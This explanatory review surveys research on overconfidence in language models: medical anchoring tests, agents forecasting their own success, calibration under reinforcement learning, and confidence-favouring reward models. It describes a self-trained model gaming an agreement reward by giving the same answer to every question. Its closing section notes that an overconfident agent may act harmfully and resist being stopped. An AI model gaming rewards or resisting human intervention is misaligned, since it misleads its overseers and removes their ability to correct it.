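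Jonathan Kim and colleagues wrote medical questions that invite a familiar but wrong answer, and reported in 2025 that language models did worse on them than physicians. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first patient's story but changes the key symptoms, so that the right diagnosis is a different disease. When GPT-5 diagnosed the first case correctly, it gave the same, now wrong, diagnosis for the second case 52% of the time. The rate was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

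The test measures how strongly these models associate a typical story with a typical disease, not whether they repeat an answer that has just worked. Its cases are also unusually ambiguous, because the researchers selected patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally likely. The three models diagnosed only 42% to 54% of the unaltered cases correctly. Physicians who checked a sample judged 96% of the pairs valid, so badly written cases are unlikely to explain most of the errors. But some of the models' correct diagnoses in the first case of a pair may have been lucky guesses, and a model that guesses the same disease twice would appear fixated on that disease.

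Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether models stop searching. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, 32 models worked on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models had to request each piece of information and give a diagnosis after each of three rounds. They obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but 26% in the third, and often left important genetic results unread. Models that obtained more of the information tended to score higher.

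The researchers also report that 66% of the first diagnoses that were not fully correct remained so at the end. They interpret this as anchoring, or staying too close to a first impression. However, about half of the diagnoses that were fully correct at first were no longer fully correct by the last round, mostly because the test then required a more exact answer, such as the genetic subtype of a leukaemia. This higher standard may also explain many of the failures to recover. Giving some models the final round's information without their earlier diagnoses would show how much those diagnoses held them back. Recovery also varied between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected only one of 14.

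*CLIMB (2026)* tests models on diagnosing patients who have several conditions at once. A model may stop asking questions because it is sure of its diagnosis, but Braitsch and colleagues think difficulty handling long conversations is a likely contributor. They warn against inferring a model's internal state from this behaviour.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 250 medical exam questions and told five models they could decline to answer. The models still chose one of the wrong options 55% to 81% of the time. Telling the models to be cautious lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. The test measures readiness to answer more than failure to keep searching, since the models had no further information to ask for.

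The same researchers gave the models realistic health questions that lacked important details. The models gave specific advice too soon in 73% to 96% of cases when nothing in the question suggested danger, but in only 5% to 36% when the question contained signs of an emergency. Other language models graded these answers, so the exact figures are less certain than those for the exam questions, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

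## How well do AI systems judge whether they will succeed?

Language models often answer before they have enough information. This would do less harm if they could predict their own failures, because they could then keep looking or ask for help. Researchers have tested this ability by asking models to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. The estimates are usually too high, though most models can tell somewhat better than chance which tasks they will fail.

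### Forecasts before a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 1,140 short programming problems. Each model estimated how likely it was to solve a problem in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in models that have it, because those models could otherwise work out the solution while making the estimate.

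Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most discriminated better than chance, meaning they tended to be more confident about the problems they could solve. In Anthropic's Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

A model's overconfidence can fall without its judgment improving. If a model always predicts an 80% chance of success and its success rate rises from 40% to 60%, its overconfidence halves although its forecasts have not changed. The improvement in discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate successes from failures, is better evidence that newer Claude models judge their own abilities more accurately.

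### Nine contracts

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming problem. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it gained $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. The model could still see earlier contracts, solutions and results.

The researchers drew on 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable problems, so half of the contracts were unsolvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

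All the models stayed overconfident. Even on the ninth contract, their average forecast was above 50%. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts somewhat and became much more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, as did those of other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5.

These models earned more mainly because they declined more contracts, not because they got much better at recognising which problems they could solve. Suppose a model ranks 100 contracts by confidence, and 35 of the top 50 are solvable, 13 of the next 40 and 2 of the last 10. If it accepts the top 90, it succeeds on 48 and fails on 42, for a profit of $6. If it keeps the same ranking but accepts only the top 50, it succeeds on 35 and fails on 15, for a profit of $20.

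A small drop in confidence can change many decisions if the model accepts only contracts whose estimated chance of success is above some threshold. A contract with a chance p of success is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a model that cared only about average profit would accept anything above 50%. If losing a dollar mattered twice as much as gaining one, the threshold would be 67%. Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all of each model's decisions fitted a threshold of this kind, and that every model was more cautious than it needed to be to maximize average profit. The decisions were reasonable given the models' forecasts, which were too high. Some of the caution may have come from the instructions, which told the models to decline any contract if they were not confident.

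The instructions also make it hard to tell how much the models learned from experience. They described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence, so a model could have lowered its forecasts by following this hint. A model also learned nothing about the contracts it declined, so one that became too cautious might never find out.

### Growing surer during a task

Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve once a model had started a task and seen how it was going. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems that require changes to existing code. A model could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem.

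All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o's overconfidence fell substantially. Models that reason at length before they act did no better than the others. When a model finished a task early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward, so a changing mix of tasks cannot explain the Sonnet models' rising confidence.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Their ability to tell the two apart (discrimination) therefore improved at first but later fell below its starting point. For several of the models, it recovered when the researchers asked for a final estimate after the models had submitted their work.

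One possible reason for the slow rise is that many steps, such as running a command or opening a file, work without error even when the basic idea is wrong. If this happens about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, it should barely change confidence. Barkan and colleagues did not test whether the models gave such steps too much weight.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has learned anything from its progress. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the ideal forecast at step t as

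c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t),

where h_t is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and Y is 1 if it finally succeeds. The paper cautions that a score calculated over all steps and tasks together can mix such foresight with the difficulty of the tasks and how far the agent has got. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If it always says 90% for the easy tasks and 10% for the hard ones, its AUROC is 0.90, even though it takes no notice of how its work is going. Barkan and colleagues compared different tasks at the same step, which removes the effect of progress but not that of difficulty.

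### Asking a second agent

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines of code across about four files. One agent did the work, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success.

Before the work, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, which is the proposed change to the code. In another version of this review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. These were the average estimates, published in February 2026:

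| When the second agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review of the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review that looked for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

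The estimates made before and after the work had Brier scores between 0.26 and 0.77. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than any of these scores.

Estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures at least as well as ordinary reviews of the patch. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but the reviewers showed no sign of the large advantage that seeing the patch should give them. In one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it could not check. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

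Kaddour and colleagues report that ordinary reviewers pointed out a patch's good features and rarely tried to prove it wrong. This resembles the positive test strategy of people who tried only numbers that fitted their rule. Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered the average estimate of success by 12 to 15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch that failed an 85% chance of success. The reviewer who looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the information the patch was meant to add, and gave it 25%.

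Asking a model to look for bugs can lower its confidence without helping it tell good patches from bad ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for both, so subtracting 12 points from every ordinary estimate would have worked as well. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failed patches and 8 for successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Those two models may have found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant. The extra checking also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

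The overconfidence did not come mainly from models favouring their own work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both overconfident about their own patches and each other's. Both rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT-5.2-Codex by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

Developers have released much more capable models since February 2026. The percentages in the table don't necessarily apply to them, because a newer model may solve more of these tasks and judge its chances differently.

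### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The second agent's confidence fell during the work for all three models, while the Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident. The drops were mostly uninformative about whether the work would succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 46 points on average when the work succeeded and by 38 when it failed, so abandoning the attempts with the largest drops would have tended to discard a larger share of the successful attempts than of the failed ones.

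The second agent may have treated unfinished work as failing work. For Claude, its average estimate of the chance of success was 17% three-quarters of the way through but 61% for the finished patch. The final reviewer received the patch without the record of how the first agent produced it, so it could not see any false starts or confusion.

In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the model judged its own work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence was consistently higher than their success rate. It suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. This fits the earlier finding that Gemma kept its first answer more often when it could see that answer, but not when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Commitment cannot explain all of the overconfidence,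 because Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had not written the patches and still rated them far too highly.

The studies also used different models and tasks, and neither team tested which difference mattered. In a direct test, the model doing the task and a separate agent would judge the same attempts at the same points.

### People and chatbots on the same tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on the same tasks and found that both could be overconfident, though chatbots were sometimes less so. When 502 people predicted American football games in the 2023–24 season, they got 60.6% of winners right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. Before the 2024 Oscars, people were overconfident about their predictions, while Gemini's average estimate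 exactly matched its average score.

A drawing game in May and June 2024 produced a clearer difference. Players tried to identify 20 quick sketches. They forecast their score after a practice round and estimated it again at the end, without having learned which answers were right:

| Player | Average score out of 20 | Forecast before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
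| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became more accurate after playing, while the chatbots' became less accurate. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of doing a task, such as how hard they struggle for an answer, and that chatbots have no such feelings to learn from. But ChatGPT's confidence in each answer did help distinguish the sketches it identified correctly from those it got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.76, close to the human figure of 0.79. ChatGPT seems to have made poor use of this information in its overall estimate. Gemini was so bad at recognising sketches that its results may reflect the limits of an early image system more than those of chatbots in general.

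In 2025, Chenjun Xu and colleagues compared models' results on multiple-choice questions with published research on people. The models' calibration depended less on question difficulty than people's does. According to Barkan and colleagues, Xu's team also found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

Agents' stated confidence still appears to be less well calibrated on harder questions. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) reported in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that its calibration error was 0.12 on factual questions, 0.45 on graduate-level science questions and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. This looks like the hard-easy effect in people.

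### The missing experiment on runs of success

None of these experiments varied only the length of a run of success, so they cannot show whether a longer run makes a model too certain. The contract experiment comes closest to doing this, because 64 of its 512 sequences begin with three solvable problems and 64 begin with three unsolvable ones. Comparing the two groups' forecasts for the fourth contract would show how much the first three results affect them, but Barkan and colleagues reported averages over all the sequences for each contract number. Only two sequences begin with eight solvable problems, too few to study long runs. Also, a solvable problem becomes a visible success only if the model accepts the contract.

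Even if confidence rose after a run of successes, this would not necessarily be a mistake. The researchers chose each problem without regard to earlier results, so past successes did not help predict the outcome of the next contract, but the models did not have this information. By Laplace's rule, someone who knew only that there had been three successes and no failures should be 80% confident of a fourth.

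A cleaner experiment would give a model the same final problem after no successes, after two and after eight. The earlier problems would need to be equally informative about the final one, and the records would need to match in other respects, such as length. Researchers could then compare the change in the model's forecast of success with the change its record justifies.

### Does stated confidence affect what a model does?

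Models usually accepted the contracts when they forecast a high chance of success, which suggests that the percentages they state are related to their decisions. But each model wrote its forecast immediately before its decision, so it may simply have made the decision match the forecast.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring confidence separately. Four models answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer and asked it how confident it was. They then repeated the questions with an extra option not to answer.

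GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time at first. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions and was right on 69.1% of the rest. It was more likely to decline questions on which its original answer had a low probability. In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. However, stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

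GPT-4o was not very good at choosing which questions to decline. Assuming it would otherwise have repeated its original answers, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, compared with 69% of those it answered.

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues calculated how the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed new questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they shifted its activity furthest towards low confidence and 7.0% when they shifted it furthest towards high confidence.

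The effect is large, but what it means is less clear. The researchers had defined high confidence as giving the best answer a much higher probability than the option to decline. The difference they added may therefore have partly represented a tendency to answer, which would reduce declining whether or not confidence changed. Their separate measurements of confidence avoid this problem, but they show only that confidence predicts the choice to answer or decline.

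In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) changed a model's words instead of its internal activity. Just before a model finished reasoning about a question, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model could then answer or call a tool for help. Across nine models with publicly available weights, each tested on two sets of questions, the share of questions on which a model called for help was typically 20.6 percentage points higher after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence. For two larger and newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the differences were 53 to 70 percentage points.

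Inserting a sentence of doubt mostly changed how often the models called for help, and did little to direct those calls to the right questions. A change of decision was appropriate if the model switched to calling for help on a question it had failed alone, or to answering one it had got right alone. In a typical test, 42% of the changes were appropriate, about 2 percentage points more than if the same number of changes had been made at random. Without any inserted sentence, the models called for help slightly more often on questions they could not answer, typically by 5.6 percentage points, so their decisions reflected their ability to a small extent.

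The experiment shows that confident sentences can change an agent's behaviour even when they carry no information about its ability. An agent might therefore stop looking for help because of an unfounded remark it made earlier about its own confidence, though nobody has shown this directly. Saxena and Upadhyay wrote the sentences themselves, so their experiment does not show that a model's own expressions of confidence have the same effect.

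A model's internal activity may contain more information about whether it will succeed than its output does. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) studied three small open models on programming and database tasks, and found that methods based on internal activity predicted success better than methods based on output. This does not show that the models could use the information themselves. The researchers could fit a predictor to a record of which attempts had succeeded, but an agent in the middle of a task does not know how it will end.

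### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A model may also appear to understand a subject better than it does. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that did not rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

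A correct definition usually counts as good evidence that a person understands something, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haiku. Let f* be the correct judgment of every possible definition and example of a concept, and let F_h be the set of all the ways in which people might judge them. A good exam is a small set of questions S such that, for every f in F_h,

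if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who passes must understand the concept, because the exam rules out every human misunderstanding. A language model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no human does, outside F_h, so it can pass the exam with f ≠ f*. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed travellers in Russia. An examiner who considers only human mistakes has a misspecified model, because her list of possible explanations omits the true one.

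The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misjudged about 27% of examples, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to write an example or to edit one so that it did or did not fit the concept. Models that also judged several examples correctly were only modestly more likely to succeed on further questions, so a short run of correct answers was weaker evidence of understanding than it would be for a person.

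Some models also gave inconsistent answers. The researchers had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier answer about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2% of the time. This inconsistency is evidently avoidable, and newer models may have less of it.

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tests to people. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes. That is plausible for rhymes but less certain for spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts, so people might also show some of the gap between defining a concept and using it.

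The result resembles the illusion of explanatory depth but differs from it in two ways. First, most people can use a zipper without being able to explain it, whereas these models often could not use concepts they could explain. Second, people with the illusion overrate their own understanding, but Mancoridis and colleagues never asked the models to rate theirs. Their study therefore shows how an examiner could overrate a model, not that the models overrated themselves. Researchers could test for the same illusion in a model by asking it to rate its understanding of a concept, having it use the concept several times, and then asking for a second rating.

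## Does training on success make AI systems too certain?

Developers train language models partly by rewarding good answers, so the models in these experiments had often been rewarded for success before the tests. That training is a plausible cause of their overconfidence. Some kinds of reward make models more certain, but the measured effects on calibration are mixed.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

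In its first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Its penalty for each fragment of text is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why training with this penalty should leave a model roughly calibrated. If the model gave too much probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, and training tends to find such improvements.

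OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes a chart, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the chart covers only questions answered with a letter from A to D.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that penalty with a simpler score. The model writes several answers to a question, and an automatic check scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more probable and the others less probable.

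Suppose a model faces many questions that it cannot tell apart. Answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the rest. If the model gives A with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

| Probability of answering A | Average pretraining penalty (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
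| 99% | 1.39 | 0.696 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.70 |

The pretraining penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, but the reward keeps rising until the model always answers A. Its output probabilities then no longer show the 30% risk of being wrong. Always answering A is a sensible way to earn points, just as a gambler can always bet on the favourite without thinking it certain to win. It is a mistake to read the model's output probabilities, or the agreement among its repeated answers, as its confidence.

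The model's answers also become less varied, which researchers measure as falling entropy. A 70–30 split between two answers has an entropy of 0.88 bits, a 99–1 split has 0.08 and complete certainty has 0. Rare answers are then hard to recover, because an answer has to appear before it can earn a reward. If an answer has a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt, 32 attempts will include it about 28% of the time, but at 0.1% the figure is only 3%.

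In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards of this kind inevitably produce overconfidence. They claim to prove that every reward-maximizing model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This claim is too strong, because a model that divides its probability between two correct solutions receives just as much reward. Certainty is also justified when the model has learned the right answer. They argue more persuasively that a model that has become certain on its training questions will tend to be certain on similar-looking new ones, even where a small difference changes the right answer.

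A model can also state its confidence in words, but this does not affect its reward. "It is certainly A" and "I am 70% sure it is A" both earn a point if A is right and nothing if it is wrong. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that nothing in this reward discourages confident mistakes. They also found that the percentages models state cluster around a few values, which right and wrong answers share. This clustering appeared before the training, so the reward did not create it, but it did not remove it either.

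### One model before and after RLVR

Ma and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through about 120 steps of training on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They measured confidence both from the probabilities of the text the model produced and from the percentages it stated. These are the averages over five sets of test problems:

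| Measure | Text probability, before | After | Stated confidence, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Calibration error fell, which seems to contradict the claim that RLVR makes calibration worse. Ma and colleagues reply that this error can fall simply because a model gets more answers right. They prefer a measure that counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, and on text probabilities this rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But under their published formula, the measure is one part of the calibration error, so it can't exceed the total of 0.248. They may have averaged over only the overconfident groups. If so, the remaining overconfidence became more severe but affected a smaller share of the answers. For stated confidence,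 the measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

The drop in AUROC is better evidence of harm. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when the researchers trained the model on programming problems, the AUROC of its text probabilities rose on all three test sets, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

In 2025, Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The researchers attributed this to the models trying alternatives and backtracking, since ordinary models also improved when prompted to think this way. RLVR could therefore make a model more certain while also teaching it to work in ways that expose its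 mistakes, and comparing finished models cannot separate these two effects.

### A bias towards extreme forecasts

A training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when the reward favours honest probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast yes-or-no events whose outcomes were partly random. The reward was a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome.

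They traced the problem to one step in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that Ma and colleagues also used. GRPO collects several forecasts for the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's three forecasts are 70%, 80% and 90%. A positive number here means that training makes the forecast more probable:

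| Forecast | Average push without dividing | Average push after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.06 | −0.54 |
| 80% | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| 90% | −0.09 | +0.44 |

When the event happens, the three rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.10, so dividing by it makes the bold forecast's small gain about ten times larger. When it does not happen, the standard deviation is 0.45, so dividing only about doubles the bold forecast's much larger loss. The honest forecast therefore becomes less probable. The imbalance grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

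In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on real laboratory results to predict whether disturbing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. GRPO's calibration error was 0.292, compared with 0.036 without the division. Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, did about as well as GRPO without the division in both experiments.

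These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models overconfident. They also don't explain what happened to Qwen3-8B. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the spread of a group's rewards depends on how many answers earned a point, not on which answer was right, so dividing by that spread does not favour bold answers in this way.

### Reward models that favour confidence

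No automatic check can grade advice or an essay. For such tasks, developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models rate answers higher just for expressing confidence. They took pairs of answers, one good and one bad, and added a random confidence score to each. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently rated the copy with a score of 7 to 10 above the copy with a score of 0 to 3, even if the answer was bad. When the good answer had the low score and the bad answer had the high one, the reward models rated the bad answer higher much more often than they did without scores.

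The compared answers were identical, so their quality cannot explain the preference. The experiment does not show where the preference came from. The reward models may have learned it from people who favour confident answers, or in some other way.

After preference training, models mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the scale, while earlier versions of the same models used a wider range. Leng and colleagues conclude that this training worsens calibration, but their measurements are mixed. Llama3-8B's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 tests. On a set of common-sense questions, for example, it fell from 0.208 to 0.173 while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. When Mistral-7B answered without reasoning first, its calibration error rose in five of six tests, each time by less than 0.02. Reward models' preference for confident answers is a reason to expect overconfidence, but a rise in accuracy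 can offset the added confidence.

### No credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60 and makes no mistakes. If it guesses, it scores about 64 and makes about 36 mistakes. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave "I don't know" no credit and the tenth gave it only partial credit.

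RLVR can create the same incentive during training. Answering "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, which is below average whenever another attempt at the question succeeds, so training makes that answer less likely. This may be one reason models kept choosing an option in Handler and colleagues' exam after the researchers removed the correct one.

A model can guess without being overconfident. If it guesses a birthday and adds that it is 1% sure, it is well calibrated. But a test that grades only the birthday gives the model no incentive to include that warning. This follows from simple arithmetic, but how much of models' actual overconfidence it explains is less certain, because Kalai and colleagues did not train similar models under different grading rules and compare them.

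### When agreement stands in for success

RLVR needs an answer key or some other way to check answers. Researchers have tried to do without such a check by rewarding a model when its answers agree with each other. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it.

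This worked surprisingly well at first. At its best, the model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training set about doubled, and on two of the three training sets it matched training with real answers. On the third, a collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Because the text had become more varied while the answers had become uniform, measuring entropy over the whole text could miss this kind of collapse.

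*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives an example from a 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-3B. When asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned full reward because all the other attempts at those questions also ended with 0.

Taking more votes does not help if the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority of 11 attempts is wrong 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. Rewarding the majority answer then makes the wrong answer more common, which makes the next vote more lopsided.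 *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more frequent as questions get harder, so the risk of reinforcing a wrong answer is greatest where the model most needs to improve.

Yet wrong votes often do less damage than this suggests. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) studied a model learning from 256 questions at once, where the majority vote was wrong on 76. They calculated that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because the other questions influenced the model far more than each question's own wrong vote did. Unrelated mistakes largely cancel out because they push the model in different directions. For example, flipping a random 30% of the rewards shrinks the average update to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its size but leaves its direction unchanged.

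Mistakes that follow a common pattern do not cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share of rewards by a rule that applied to every question, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. Training with rewards that favoured confident answers on every question also worked measurably worse than training with real answer keys. Giving the same answer to every question is an extreme case of a shared mistake, which may be why self-training can succeed for hundreds of steps and then collapse. Where mistakes do cancel out, they do so only approximately over a whole run, since the model trained on real answers still finished ahead.

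*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that collapse became much less severe when the researchers replaced some of the votes with true answers, mainly on questions where the vote was wrong. Wrong votes are probably not the only cause, however, because one of the models sometimes became unstable even when it trained only on true answers.

### How far the comparison with people goes

In people and in models, reward strengthens whatever came before it, including parts that did not contribute to the success. Standard GRPO gives every word of a right answer the same credit. A solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound proof. Such luck should average out over many questions, but a bad habit that rarely changes the final answer may persist.

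The explanations based on pride do not carry over, because nothing in these algorithms depends on self-esteem. An AI model can become more certain without any self-attribution bias. During training, a reward directly changes how probable the model's next answers are, without the model seeing a record of its successes. The trader in Gervais and Odean's model, by contrast, counts his correct forecasts and draws a conclusion about his talent. Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment was closer to the trader's situation, because the AI models could read their earlier results before making the next forecast.

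Self-training has a closer human counterpart in the overconfident man in Heidhues and colleagues' theory. His forecasts come true every time, although he is wrong about both himself and the world. Similarly, a model that always gives the same answer passes every check against its own answers, and the reward doesn't push it to try another.

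## What happens when an artificial agent is too sure of its own model?

An AI agent acts on its beliefs. It may use a learned model of the world to predict what each action would lead to, and a model of people's preferences to judge whether that result is good. Here a "model" means a set of assumptions used for prediction, whether or not they are part of a language model. An agent that is too sure of either model can choose a harmful action and have no reason to let anyone stop it.

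### The optimizer's curse

The simplest way to plan with a learned model is to predict the result of every available action and take the action with the best predicted result. Even if the predictions are right on average, the prediction for the chosen action will tend to be too optimistic. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Consider a delivery robot that can take any of three routes, all of which take exactly 30 minutes. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The robot picks the route with the shortest estimate, which looks fastest only because of its error. The best of three such estimates is too good by 0.85 standard deviations on average, so the robot expects a trip of 26.6 minutes. The gap grows with the number of routes it compares:

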